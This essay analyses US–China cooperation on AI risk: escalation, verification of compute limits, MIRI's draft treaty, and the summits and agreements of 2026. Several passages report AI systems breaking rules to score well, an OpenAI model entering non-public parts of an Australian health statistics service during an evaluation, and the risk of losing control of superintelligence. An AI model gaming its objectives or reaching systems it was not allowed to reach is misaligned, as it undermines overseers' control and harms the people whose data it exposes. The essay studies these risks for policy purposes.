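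Neither country would give up much military power by adopting common tests. Some other rules would be harder to agree on. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so restrictions on this would hurt them more than their main American competitors. Governments also hack each other, and some tolerate criminal gangs that attack only foreigners, so they have mixed feelings about AI that finds security flaws. By contrast, few governments would see any benefit in terrorists using a contagious disease as a weapon.

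### Accidental escalation

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Military AI could leave people less time for such judgements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that fast autonomous weapons could do a lot of damage before either side had clearly crossed a red line, and that a hotline is less useful when leaders have only minutes to decide.

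AI could also lead governments to misjudge their own strength. Rendall and colleagues describe how a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already hacked its systems. AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might expect to win.

AI advisers might make better decisions than frightened people, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Rivera and colleagues (2024), who found worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation in the language models of the time. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the finding is a reason for caution but doesn't establish how current models would behave.

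Governments could adopt modest rules against accidental war, such as warning each other of incidents or promising that only people will decide to launch nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a more ambitious "AI cartel", in which leading countries and companies would use markers, separate hardware or special safety procedures to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI.

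Each side wants to avoid an accidental war, but each also wants weapons that react faster than its enemy's. A country that fears losing its nuclear forces in a surprise attack may be especially tempted to automate their launch. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent. Governments also sometimes deliberately use the risk of escalation to make a rival back down, so they may welcome a hotline but still resist rules that would make their threats less frightening.

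### Staying ahead, cheating and entrenched power

A government can accept that a disaster would hurt everyone and still care more about its position relative to its rivals. On 26 September 2026, President Trump said he would rather not combine American and Chinese work on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

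If the danger is human extinction, this objection fails, because no country would survive to use its lead. The objection is much stronger if the likely harm is smaller or the risk seems remote. Negotiators could try to design rules that preserve the lead, such as a six-month pause by both countries, but the leading country would have to believe that its rival had really stopped.

A country that secretly broke a limit on advanced AI could gain the advantage that the limit was meant to deny everyone, while honest countries fell behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that governments would therefore need reliable verification and strong penalties, perhaps for even small violations. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point and admit that few people have worked out anything more specific.

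Katzke and Futerman are too hopeful that fear of war might be enough to enforce the agreement. They argue that a rational government would not want to restart a race that could destroy it, but in their own example, a government that sees a 20 percent chance of a rival's superintelligence builds one itself. A government that doubts the danger has even less reason to keep its word. Cheating is a smaller problem for rules against misuse, because a government that secretly skipped the safety tests would gain little and put its own people at risk.

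The most ambitious proposals would put all work on superintelligence under one international body, as American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946. This would prevent a race between states, but Katzke and Futerman's warning about the few people in control would then apply to the whole world. Even a looser arrangement could entrench today's leaders. Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would deliberately admit only some countries, and the others might see it as a way to keep them out, much as some regard the privileges of the five recognised nuclear powers.

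But an international body can supervise a technology without owning it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear plants but has no nuclear weapons. Governments could also give the rules an expiry date or offer other countries a share in the benefits. Leaving AI uncontrolled would not prevent power from becoming concentrated, since the winner of a race might end up with more power than any international body. But a supervisor with less power can do less about a superpower that refuses to stop.

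### Do accidents change minds?

These rules have little chance if leaders do not believe in the danger. On 26 September, Trump compared warnings about AI with other supposed "hoaxes", including global warming, and said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unlikely disaster is worth guarding against. They add that 40 percent of the AI experts in the 2023 survey saw at least a 50 percent chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

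Events might persuade leaders whom surveys have not persuaded. Rendall and colleagues argue that some AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when this helps them score well. They cite investigations from summer 2026, including one into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic over safety, and Amodei and Altman announced their slowdowns. At a summit in Washington on 24 September, President Xi Jinping said that AI should remain "always under human control". The next day the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super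 intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The timing suggests that the summer's events helped, but AI was already on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in May. The new wording means little by itself, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI. His remarks about brakes and hoaxes came the day after the White House announced the dialogue. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that by 2 October he had again rejected such calls and had announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. The alarm of 2026 made it easier for the two governments to talk, but it did not lead Trump to accept limits.

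Small accidents are also ambiguous, because a worried official may see an AI that breaks its rules as a warning, while a sceptic may conclude that people noticed the problem and dealt with it. Concern can fade too. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Roussel and colleagues count among the signs of growing concern, made developers share test results with the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues see similar complacency about nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led governments to behave as if deterrence could never fail.

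Governments could learn from a failed terrorist attack or a near miss between two navies, because they would still be there to change the rules afterwards. They might not get that chance after losing control of a superintelligence.

### Where the common interest is strongest

The United States and China have the strongest reason to agree on rules against the misuse of AI by small groups, especially for biological weapons. Neither country would gain from such an attack, and their leaders can fear an attack without believing in superintelligence. Common tests for this risk would also do little to change the balance of power.

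The risk of accidental escalation gives the two rivals a clear but narrower common interest. Both would welcome a way to keep a misunderstanding from becoming a war, but neither wants to give up faster weapons. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

Of the dangers the rivals share, losing control of superintelligence could do the most harm, but it currently gives them the weakest reason to accept joint limits. Their leaders disagree about how serious the danger is, and the most effective rules would require the United States to stop advancing while it is ahead. Sharing safety research is easier because it doesn't require the United States to stop. If both governments came to think they were likely to lose control of superintelligence, avoiding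 that would become their strongest common interest, since neither could expect to benefit from building it first.

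## Could rivals check that an AI agreement was being kept?

Neither superpower is likely to accept a limit on advanced AI unless it can check whether the other is complying. But an inspector with enough access to detect cheating will often see other secrets too.

### How much can a state afford to show?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections under any arms-control deal must be thorough enough to deter cheating. But the inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal.

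The more a state could gain by secretly building AGI, the more closely its rival would need to monitor it. Suppose a state gains 40 points if it cheats unnoticed and loses 60 if its rival catches it. It will comply only if the chance of detection is above 40 percent. Satellites alone might give the rival a 20 percent chance, visits to declared sites 50 percent, and free access to every building 90 percent, so visits to declared sites are enough. If the gain from cheating rises to 240, the chance of detection has to be above 80 percent. That requires free access, which might also show the rival where to aim its missiles.

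Coe and Vaynman find that rivals could always make a deal if inspectors learned only whether a state was cheating, however tempting it was to cheat and however little the rivals trusted each other. Perfect inspectors would report a violation at once, so the victim would be no worse off than if it had never signed. Distrust blocks a deal only when inspection also reveals information of military value.

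Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The battleship limits of 1922 avoided this problem because spies could check them without inspections.

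The two requirements are hardest to reconcile when the banned activity takes place near other secrets and is small, quick, possible at many sites or similar to civilian work. A country with a free press and privately owned facilities has less left to hide, so the same inspection might reveal more secrets in China than in the United States, although American AI companies have military customers and valuable trade secrets.

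### The "dead zone"

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning to AI and place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and are so mixed together that inspectors cannot check one without exposing the other. An inspector who examined an AI model thoroughly might see its algorithms, its training data and its owner's plans for using it, whereas a nuclear inspector in a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

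They also expect AI to move other weapons into the dead zone. Warships have always needed quarters for a crew, which helps distinguish them from cargo ships. With AI navigation, a navy could fit missile launchers to an ordinary cargo ship and send it out without a crew.

Governments can sometimes make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to distinguish. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while their space programmes kept large liquid-fuelled rockets, which could lift heavier payloads, above ground. As a side effect, missiles and space rockets became easy to tell apart.

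Vaynman and Volpe want their proposed cartel of leading states and companies to do the same for AI on purpose. Members would put a verifiable digital marker in every military AI system, run these systems on special chips, or develop them on networks cut off from civilian ones. Auditors would check that the markers were present and working. Countries outside the cartel could buy advanced military AI only if they followed the same rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires safeguards from countries that buy civilian nuclear technology.

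Companies might have commercial reasons to join. Vaynman and Volpe point out that certified timber sells at higher prices, and that American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments buy a lot of AI and could require the markers in what they buy.

Governments have weaker incentives, because the defence ministry that insists on markers is also the customer most likely to want a secret system without one. A marker can prove that a system is military, but unmarked systems may be military too, so auditors looking for cheats would have to examine those and would be back in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe reply that early commitments make later deception harder. Iran's nuclear work, for example, was harder to hide because Iran had already accepted inspections.

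They also say a cartel can survive only if no member can keep a secret lead for long or gain much from one, and if the first country to reach AGI cannot eliminate its rivals. These conditions are plausible if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, but much less plausible if AI progress compounds. Vaynman and Volpe expected breakthroughs to stay visible because private companies lead the field, but outsiders could not see much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

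Even a successful cartel would mainly reduce suspicion about weapons. It would do little to stop a company from losing control of a superintelligence it had built for civilian customers.

### Counting chips

A limit on computing power removes one obstacle to verification, the difficulty of telling military AI from civilian AI, because it applies to any large training run, whatever its purpose. In 1946, American consultants proposed banning nationally run uranium enrichment plants for a similar reason.

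The size of a training run is only a stand-in for how dangerous an AI is. Scher and Thiergart (2025) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that banning dangerous AI directly would be better, but nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such a rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty adds that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, but AI hardware passes through a few bottlenecks.

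Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI does not depend on rare materials or specialised factories in the way that some technologies do, and that Chinese firms such as DeepSeek have built competitive models despite American chip controls. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that AI chips depend on TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and fast memory from only three companies. DeepSeek's success with limited chips does not show that anyone could secretly build a factory to make them. China has a growing chip industry, though, so inspectors would need access there as well as in Taiwan.

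Large data centres are also hard to hide. Analysts often measure computing power in multiples of the Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One program that searches satellite images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the four smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to spot because one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

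The threshold of 10,000 chips rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest with further work, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for.

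### How better algorithms weaken a limit

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed. Each chip then performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a run at the limit needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can reach the same capability with a third of the previous year's computing power.

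| Years after signing | Operations for the same capability | Chips for a 100-day run | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 10 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1 megawatt |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 0.4 megawatts |

Satellites would probably find the site needed in the first year but could easily miss the smaller one needed two years later. A fixed limit would also allow more dangerous systems over time. After two years, a legal training run of 10²⁶ operations would achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10²⁶ at signing. To keep the most capable legal system from improving, negotiators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and each cut would bring more companies and smaller buildings under inspection.

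The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Across that range, the run in the example would need about 1,000 to 8,800 chips after two years.

METR found that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled, which suggests that efficiency may now be rising faster too. METR measured what models could do rather than how much computing power a fixed ability required, so its finding does not translate directly into a rate of efficiency gains. But if the pace of those gains had also doubled, to ninefold a year, 360 chips would be enough after two years instead of four.

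### Ways of checking

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a chip register and seven include on-site inspectors. Six would use satellites, five would protect whistleblowers, and four would rely on mechanisms built into the chips. These methods detect different kinds of cheating.

| Method | What it can detect | How ready it is | What it exposes |
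|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Chips that disappear between the factory and the data centre | Feasible now for new chips, harder for those already sold | Who owns how much computing power, and where |
| Site inspection | Undeclared chips at a known site, and banned training if inspectors can study how the chips are used | Inspectors could start now, but some technical checks need more work | The site's layout, and possibly code, data and military projects |
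| On-chip mechanisms | Banned uses of a chip, without an inspector present | Two to five years for versions that could resist a capable state | Little if well designed, but a remote off switch could be a target for hackers |
| Intelligence gathering | Large hidden sites, and sometimes smaller ones through spies or intercepted messages | In use now | Nothing by consent, though sharing evidence can reveal an agency's sources |
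| Whistleblowers | Secret research and small projects that satellites would miss | Needs legal protection and safe ways to report | Whatever the informant knows, including unrelated secrets |

Registration and satellite images show where the chips are, but not what they are being used for. That may be enough to establish that a country has no large undeclared data centre, but not that a declared one is being used within the rules.

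To check how a company uses its chips, inspectors could measure power and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job and compare the results. They could also make some violations impractical, for example by requiring slow connections between chips. A data centre could then serve customers but not train large models, because training with 2025 methods required much faster connections than running a finished model. If nothing else gave enough assurance, the operator could switch off the chips while inspectors watched.

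Koopmanschap and Barten expect registration and site inspection to keep working as limits fall, but to cost more. Finding hidden chips is likely to fail first. If every new chip were registered, inspectors would only have to look for chips made earlier, which would also become outdated. That is a strong reason to register chips early, even before governments agree on what to limit. However, Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

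### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed proposal is the draft agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published for MIRI in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It aims to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join.

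- **Training.** The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. For further training of models that already existed, the ban would start at 10²³.
- **Chips.** Within 120 days, countries would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites. They would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.
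- **Inspections of suspected sites.** A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's Executive Council, up to 20 times a year. Both the country under inspection and the one that asked for the visit would approve the inspectors.
- **Whistleblowers.** Members would offer asylum to people who reported violations, and their families, and would treat secrecy clauses in their contracts as void.

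The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, since the worked example shows how quickly such research could make the limits useless. Inspectors would interview researchers and monitor their workplaces. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable, but they admit that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

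If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could sabotage or bomb a project that threatened to produce superintelligence, and other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. This resembles the threat in MAIM, except that countries would have agreed to it beforehand. A government under attack might still break its promise.

The ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations is strict. Other proposals set the limit between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, and DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model it released in 2024. A low limit leaves a wide margin of safety but is hard to enforce. With the chips in the worked example, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs only 290 chips for 100 days, and satellites cannot reliably find so few. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find the small sites through national police and sales records. That could work if a company was hiding chips from its government,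 but not if the government was hiding them from its rival.

Another weakness of the inspection rules is that either the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. They would be the Executive Council's only members at first, and both would have to agree before it could order an inspection. Baruch complained about the same veto problem in 1946. Refusing an inspection would at least arouse suspicion, and both countries would keep their own intelligence services.

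The treaty's method also assumes that AI systems cannot do research that speeds up the creation of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wrote that the systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do this, so inspectors could concentrate on training. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is no longer true. Scher and colleagues say that once AI systems can do such research, governments must also control how people use them. Inspectors would then have to distinguish forbidden AI research from ordinary programming, perhaps by reading users' requests, which would expose far more commercial and military information. Aaron Scher acknowledged in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that it is hard to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity.

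Critics also object that countries outside the treaty could keep developing AI and overtake its members. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could stop those countries without worldwide membership. This is plausible for most countries as long as dangerous AI needs many advanced chips. It would not work without China, and it would become less reliable as the number of chips needed fell.

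Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, everyone would lose some of the benefits of better AI, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor researchers. They also acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. They suggest starting with openness and confidence-building measures, which would be useful even if governments never accepted the full treaty.

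### Would a quantum computer be easier to find?

A state could easily prove that it had a code-breaking quantum computer by publishing the prime factors of an RSA-2048 number that a rival had chosen. Proving that it had no such machine would be much harder.

A hidden quantum computer would be harder to detect than a large AI training run under most of the conditions that Coe and Vaynman identify. A state needs only one machine, and an atom-based design might fit in an ordinary laboratory, without the cooling towers that reveal a large data centre. Even if inspectors found the machine, they could not tell its purpose from the hardware. A state would most likely hide it inside an intelligence agency, where an inspection could expose many other secrets.

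A register of sales of the scarce parts could still point to a secret project. Rivals can also accept a higher risk of missing a code-breaking computer, because a secret one becomes less useful to a state as its targets replace their encryption. There is no similar defence that makes it safe to miss a secret superintelligence project.

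## What have governments agreed about advanced AI?

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limited how capable an AI system could be. Governments had made many other agreements about AI, which differ mainly in how much they require. Some commit governments only to talk. Others have them exchange information, such as test results or warnings of accidents. A political commitment is a public promise that a government can legally break, while a binding rule has legal force.

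The United States and China have no binding agreement on AI. They have held talks, planned a channel for warnings, and promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. They may also have made a similar promise about other military operations.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States had adopted the same policy in 2022, but China had not publicly stated this position before.

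Both countries gave up little by making the promise, because neither was known to be planning to let a computer launch its missiles. The promise also leaves many military uses of AI uncovered. For example, if an AI early-warning system wrongly reported an attack and a president ordered retaliation, the promise would not be broken, because a person would still have made the decision. Neither government offered the other a way to check that it was keeping its word.

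The two countries had begun official talks on AI in Geneva that May. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the talks lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the second round never took place.

### The talks resume

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to resume official talks on AI. Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a plan for a best-practices protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. Neither government published an agenda.

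The two sides also described the summit as a whole differently. Washington emphasised deals while Beijing emphasised a doctrine for the relationship, according to *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), which calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity".

China and the United States held their first AI talks of Trump's second term in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the US. China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

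Days later, Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Their texts are nearly identical apart from the vocabulary. The White House fact sheet, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and reports that the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry's version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), refers to AI throughout instead.

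The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean AI in general. It could cause problems if they ever write a rule, because superintelligence in the usual sense does not exist yet, so a rule covering only superintelligence would not apply to any current system.

According to the Chinese text, the two countries' armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups it set up as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

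China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave a warmer account of the discussion. He said the leaders had pointed out that the two countries should draw on their respective strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). On the same day, Trump said he would rather not combine American and Chinese work on AI. So the leaders had agreed to talk, but not on how closely to cooperate.

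### What counts as an incident?

The incident channel is the most practical agreement between the two countries. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described it as a direct way for the governments to alert each other to serious incidents (reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that no public document explains who would staff the channel, which incidents either side should report, or what should happen after an alert.

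In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

If a model did the same to a Chinese government system, Chinese officials might see the intrusion before they received any explanation and take it for an American intelligence operation. A quick warning through the channel could prevent that mistake. But the company would probably find out before the American government, which could warn Beijing in time only if the company told it quickly. Beijing would also have to believe the warning, even though a government caught hacking would have an incentive to blame a runaway AI. The channel would work better if the two sides agreed beforehand what evidence should accompany a warning.

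In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They find that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

The maritime talks also show how such arrangements fail. China cancelled them in August 2022 in protest at the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to stop talking during such crises, when an AI channel would be most useful. The Cold War hotline had an advantage because neither Washington nor Moscow treated answering it as a concession.

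### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covers only nuclear weapons.

Bessent's descriptions of the promise vary. AsiaOne reports that he also said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The wider version of the promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, but this narrower one might allow that if a commander had approved the operation.

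The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, but Xinhua does not mention military decisions, and it presents the statement as Xi's view without listing it among the things the two sides agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails". It also reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition.

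As far as is publicly known, neither government has issued a written text of the military promise. For now, the only public evidence for it is an account of a private conversation by one American official, Bessent. His account may well be accurate, since such a promise would suit both governments. But a Chinese officer who had to apply the promise would have no text to consult, and a future American president could reasonably doubt that it existed.

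In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed written principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China declined to endorse them.

Even a signed text would have to define what it means for a human to be involved. If an AI system proposes 500 targets an hour and one officer must approve each one, the officer has about seven seconds per target. The officer is involved in every decision but hardly controls any of them. A rival also couldn't tell from outside whether the officer had checked the targets or approved them without checking.

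On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, Washington tightened controls on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Bessent said competition would not affect the military promise. Xi still went ahead with a friendly meeting, which gives that claim some support. It may also mean the promise was so vague that neither side saw any point in withholding it.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, much as Singer had proposed in May. China did not list testing among the dialogue's subjects in its public summary. Xinhua did not mention a separate session on AI in its account of the Shenzhen meeting, so it is unclear whether the exchange promised for November went beyond the leaders' conversation.

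The next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. Trump said in early December that Xi would attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda by July and that some of those involved saw it mainly as a setting for a Trump–Xi meeting. The leaders will have less time for AI because they also need to discuss trade. The US–China tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

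### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Far more countries have taken part in a series of AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul six months later, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

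The summits then grew larger and paid less attention to extreme risks. About 60 countries signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that was mostly about spreading AI's benefits and relied on voluntary measures. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

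More governments signed the declaration in New Delhi than the one at Bletchley Park, but it committed them to less on safety. The promises companies made in Seoul may have had more practical effect than any of the governments' declarations, because they describe what a particular company will do. However, no government can enforce them, and a company can rewrite its own framework.

### Panels, institutes and treaties

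| Body or rule | Strength | Members | Powers | One result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Talk | All UN members | Discusses policy but cannot make rules | A timetable of meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Talk, as China proposed it in 2025 | Open to all countries | To coordinate rules and share technology | A proposed headquarters in Shanghai |
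| UN scientific panel | Information | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Writes a yearly summary of the evidence | The General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | Information | Experts, with advisers from about 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD | Reviews research but does not recommend policy | Full editions in 2025 and 2026 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Information | Began with nine countries and the EU | Compares testing methods but cannot block a model's release | Joint tests of AI agents in 2025 |
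| AI summits | Political commitment | 28 countries at first, later more than 80 | None | The 2024 safety promises by 16 companies |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on countries that ratify it, once in force | Signatories include the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States | Requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used | The first international treaty on AI, open for signature since September 2024 |
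| EU AI Act | Binding | The EU's 27 countries | Allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover on developers of general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks |

The scientific bodies could help rivals agree on how serious the danger is, which would remove one possible cause of a race. Both Chinese and Western experts have worked on the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. One speaker in a panel discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* said the report was meant to provide a "ground truth" without prescribing policy. Bengio argued that testers should assess the risks of each capability separately, because models are much better at some tasks than others.

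American support for this work has weakened. The United States declined to back the report's 2026 edition and was one of two countries to vote against the appointment of the UN's scientific panel, while 117 voted for it. A panel can publish good research without American approval, but American companies build most of the leading models, and outside scientists need their help to study unreleased systems.

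The network of safety institutes includes the United States and Britain, but China was not among its founders. Britain's institute has tested leading companies' models before release and publishes its testing software for anyone to use. The institutes can develop common tests, but China's developers have no obligation to use them.

The two binding instruments cover different things. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its convention deals with harms such as discrimination and interference with elections, and takes effect only after five countries, including at least three Council members, ratify it. The Biden administration signed it in 2024, but a signature alone does not bind a country to carry it out.

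The EU's AI Act is the strongest set of rules on advanced AI that any group of countries shares. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the limit in the earlier example of a verifiable agreement. The developer of such a model must test it, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. From August 2026, the Commission can fine developers that breach these duties. The Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. However, it mainly regulates what companies put on the European market, so a laboratory in California or Beijing may be able to use a powerful model for its own research without being covered.

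The convention does not cover national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect national security. The AI Act excludes military uses, and the UN panel and the Global Dialogue are also confined to civilian matters. The uses of AI that most worry rival states are therefore covered only by unenforceable promises, such as those made in Lima and, by Bessent's account, in Shenzhen.

### Who writes the rules?

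China and the United States also compete over international rules. In July 2025, at an annual conference in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which he presented as a way to keep AI from being limited to a few countries and companies. At the 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026). Those countries may care more about affordable models, training and data centres than about preventing the loss of control of a superintelligence.

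Bessent has similar ambitions for American rules. In May he said the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and spread them around the world. Fudan University observes that this would make the talks with China a starting point for rules other countries would be expected to follow.

Rival sets of rules need not make AI more dangerous if both require similar tests. But a country choosing between two sponsors can ask each for easier terms, and neither sponsor will want to lose a customer by insisting on strict safety checks. A small set of tests that Washington and Beijing both accepted would reduce the temptation to relax those checks.

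### Did better AI bring governments to the table?

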